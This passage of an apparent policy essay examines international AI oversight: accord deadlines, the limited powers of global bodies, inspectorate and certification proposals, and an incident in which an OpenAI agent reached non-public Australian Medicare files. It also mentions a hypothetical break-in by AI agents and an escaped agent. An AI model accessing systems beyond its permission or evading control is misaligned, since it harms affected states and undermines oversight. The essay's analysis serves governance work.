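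The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore have no finished standards to check against for a month.

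OpenAI says its November agreements with four outside assessors meet its commitments under the accord. The auditor clause may have a greater effect on signatories that have not yet let evaluators work inside the company.

### What international bodies can demand

| Body | Can it demand evidence? | Can it enter a laboratory? | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | No | No | No |
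| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Only by binding resolution | Only by binding resolution | Only by binding resolution |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | No, but its members can under their own laws | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Australia, Britain, the European Union, Japan and the United States, but not China. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which matters because two institutes can get different scores from the same model by giving it different tools. But members don't have to share models or confidential results with each other, and their agreements with developers may forbid it.

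The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Governments and others discuss AI at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts summarise research and may not prescribe policy. They could still help reviewers by establishing which tests scientists trust, but they work from evidence that developers and researchers choose to release.

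Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI's risks on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. The briefing imposed no duties on their companies. In principle the Council could go much further, as it did in its 1991 resolution requiring Iraq to admit weapons inspectors. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto such a resolution.

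Two days after the briefing, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In an emergency, the channel could help officials work out quickly whether, for example, a break-in at a power company by the other country's AI agents was a deliberate attack, but it doesn't give either country the right to see the other's logs.

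The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. Members must provide for domestic oversight, but they choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies. The convention excludes national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so little of it applies to a model that a company is still developing.

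Governments have not used the AI summits to fill these gaps. The first summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. MeriTalk quotes the 2026 New Delhi declaration as stressing "industry-led voluntary measures".

### Australia and the Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files through the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the breach later that month.

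OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A duty to notify within 72 hours of finding out would have shortened only the second delay, requiring OpenAI to tell Australia by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI would have found out sooner only if it had better monitoring or the portal's operators had noticed the intrusion themselves.

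When the government found out, it depended on OpenAI for most of the explanation. Australian investigators could examine their own servers to see which files the agent had opened, but OpenAI had the model, its instructions, its reasoning and any copies of the files. In a criminal investigation, Australia could ask American authorities to obtain evidence, but such requests often take months. It could also stop buying OpenAI's products. Even as a member of the network of institutes, it had no right to send an inspector to San Francisco.

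Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed a treaty that requires a country to notify other countries if a radioactive release could affect them. A similar treaty for AI could require governments to make a company promptly notify another state if the company's agent breaks into that state's systems, and preserve the agent's records. It could also let the affected state's investigators question the company. This would require much less of developers than a review before every release, and even rival states have an interest in hearing about break-ins to their own systems.

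### An inspectorate or a certificate

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most capable AI projects might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The AI agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards, and restrict deployment. The IAEA checks countries' declarations of nuclear material by visiting sites, counting the material, and installing seals and cameras. It cannot punish countries, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council.

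Critics object that software is much easier to hide than uranium. A trained model fits on ordinary storage devices, and a copy is identical to the original. Supporters reply that training a frontier model requires a large data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. This reply is good for training but much weaker for internal deployment, because a company could declare every chip and still misdescribe what its agents were doing on them. Inspectors would also need logs and staff interviews.

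Secrecy is a harder problem. An American company that worries about METR leaking secrets to a competitor will worry far more about an inspector from China, and Chinese developers will feel the same about American inspectors. Mixed teams could work on sealed computers and publish only agreed conclusions, but the inspectors would still remember what they saw. Researchers are working on hardware that might confirm how a company used its chips without revealing its code, but governments could not yet rely on it for a treaty.

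The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. An AI treaty on the same pattern would exempt the United States and China from mandatory inspections. Members could also withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, the year after it expelled inspectors. The expulsion warned other governments, but a warning would help less if a country needed only a few more weeks to finish a dangerous model.

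Some proposals would have the agency enforce a halt to work on superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Their supporters accept that this would delay benefits and risk leaking sensitive information. The United States would also lose its lead. Only governments that consider the danger extreme are likely to agree.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using trade to press countries to regulate their AI developers. An international organisation would certify the countries that did so properly. Member countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from those countries.

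Aviation works partly like this. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's safety regulator fell short of international standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico regained its top rating in 2023, after changes to its oversight. The restriction gave the airlines a reason to want a better regulator, and American officials did not have to inspect every Mexican aircraft.

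An import ban doesn't apply to an AI model that a company uses only internally. Certifying countries rather than products partly solves this, because the standard could require each country's regulator to supervise internal deployment. The threat of losing access to chips could influence even a developer with no foreign customers. But a country with a huge home market and its own chip industry could ignore both import bans and chip restrictions, and governments might use certification to protect local companies from foreign competition.

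Certification looks more achievable than an international inspectorate because each government keeps its own inspectors. But it needs a standard that members trust, and AISI's doubts about certifying a single system also apply. Countries could begin by certifying procedures they can already check, such as whether a regulator receives unredacted reports and can interview staff. They could also accept each other's test results, so that developers don't go through ten versions of the same review and scarce testers can work on other models.

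### Five limits with different remedies

AISI and CAISI cannot hold a release because they lack the legal power to do so. Legislation can grant that power within a country's territory. The Fable 5 case shows that the power to stop a model is separate from the ability to examine it, since the Commerce Department acted without having found the flaw itself.

Before any release decision, the institute needs the developer's consent to access the model. A developer that disliked the last report can offer less testing time or fewer versions. A right to demand access would solve this problem even if the institute still had no power over release, and it would probably face less opposition than a veto.

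Legislation can make the staff shortage worse. CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations from August 2024, when it made its first agreements, to May 2026, or about two a month. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models in ten days. If a law required a government test for each one, CAISI would need many more people or much shorter tests.

Governments create some of the secrecy themselves. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so an outside scientist can't check whether its threshold makes sense, and an allied institute may not learn why a model crossed it. Officials could let cleared experts from outside the agency review the test, then publish the experts' judgement without the tasks.

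Rivalry between states would remain even with good laws and enough staff. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's officials inspect its best models while it believes those models could decide a war or an economic contest. Both can still gain from sharing narrower information, such as a warning that an agent has escaped and a description of how to recognise it. This would not require either side to reveal how it built the model.
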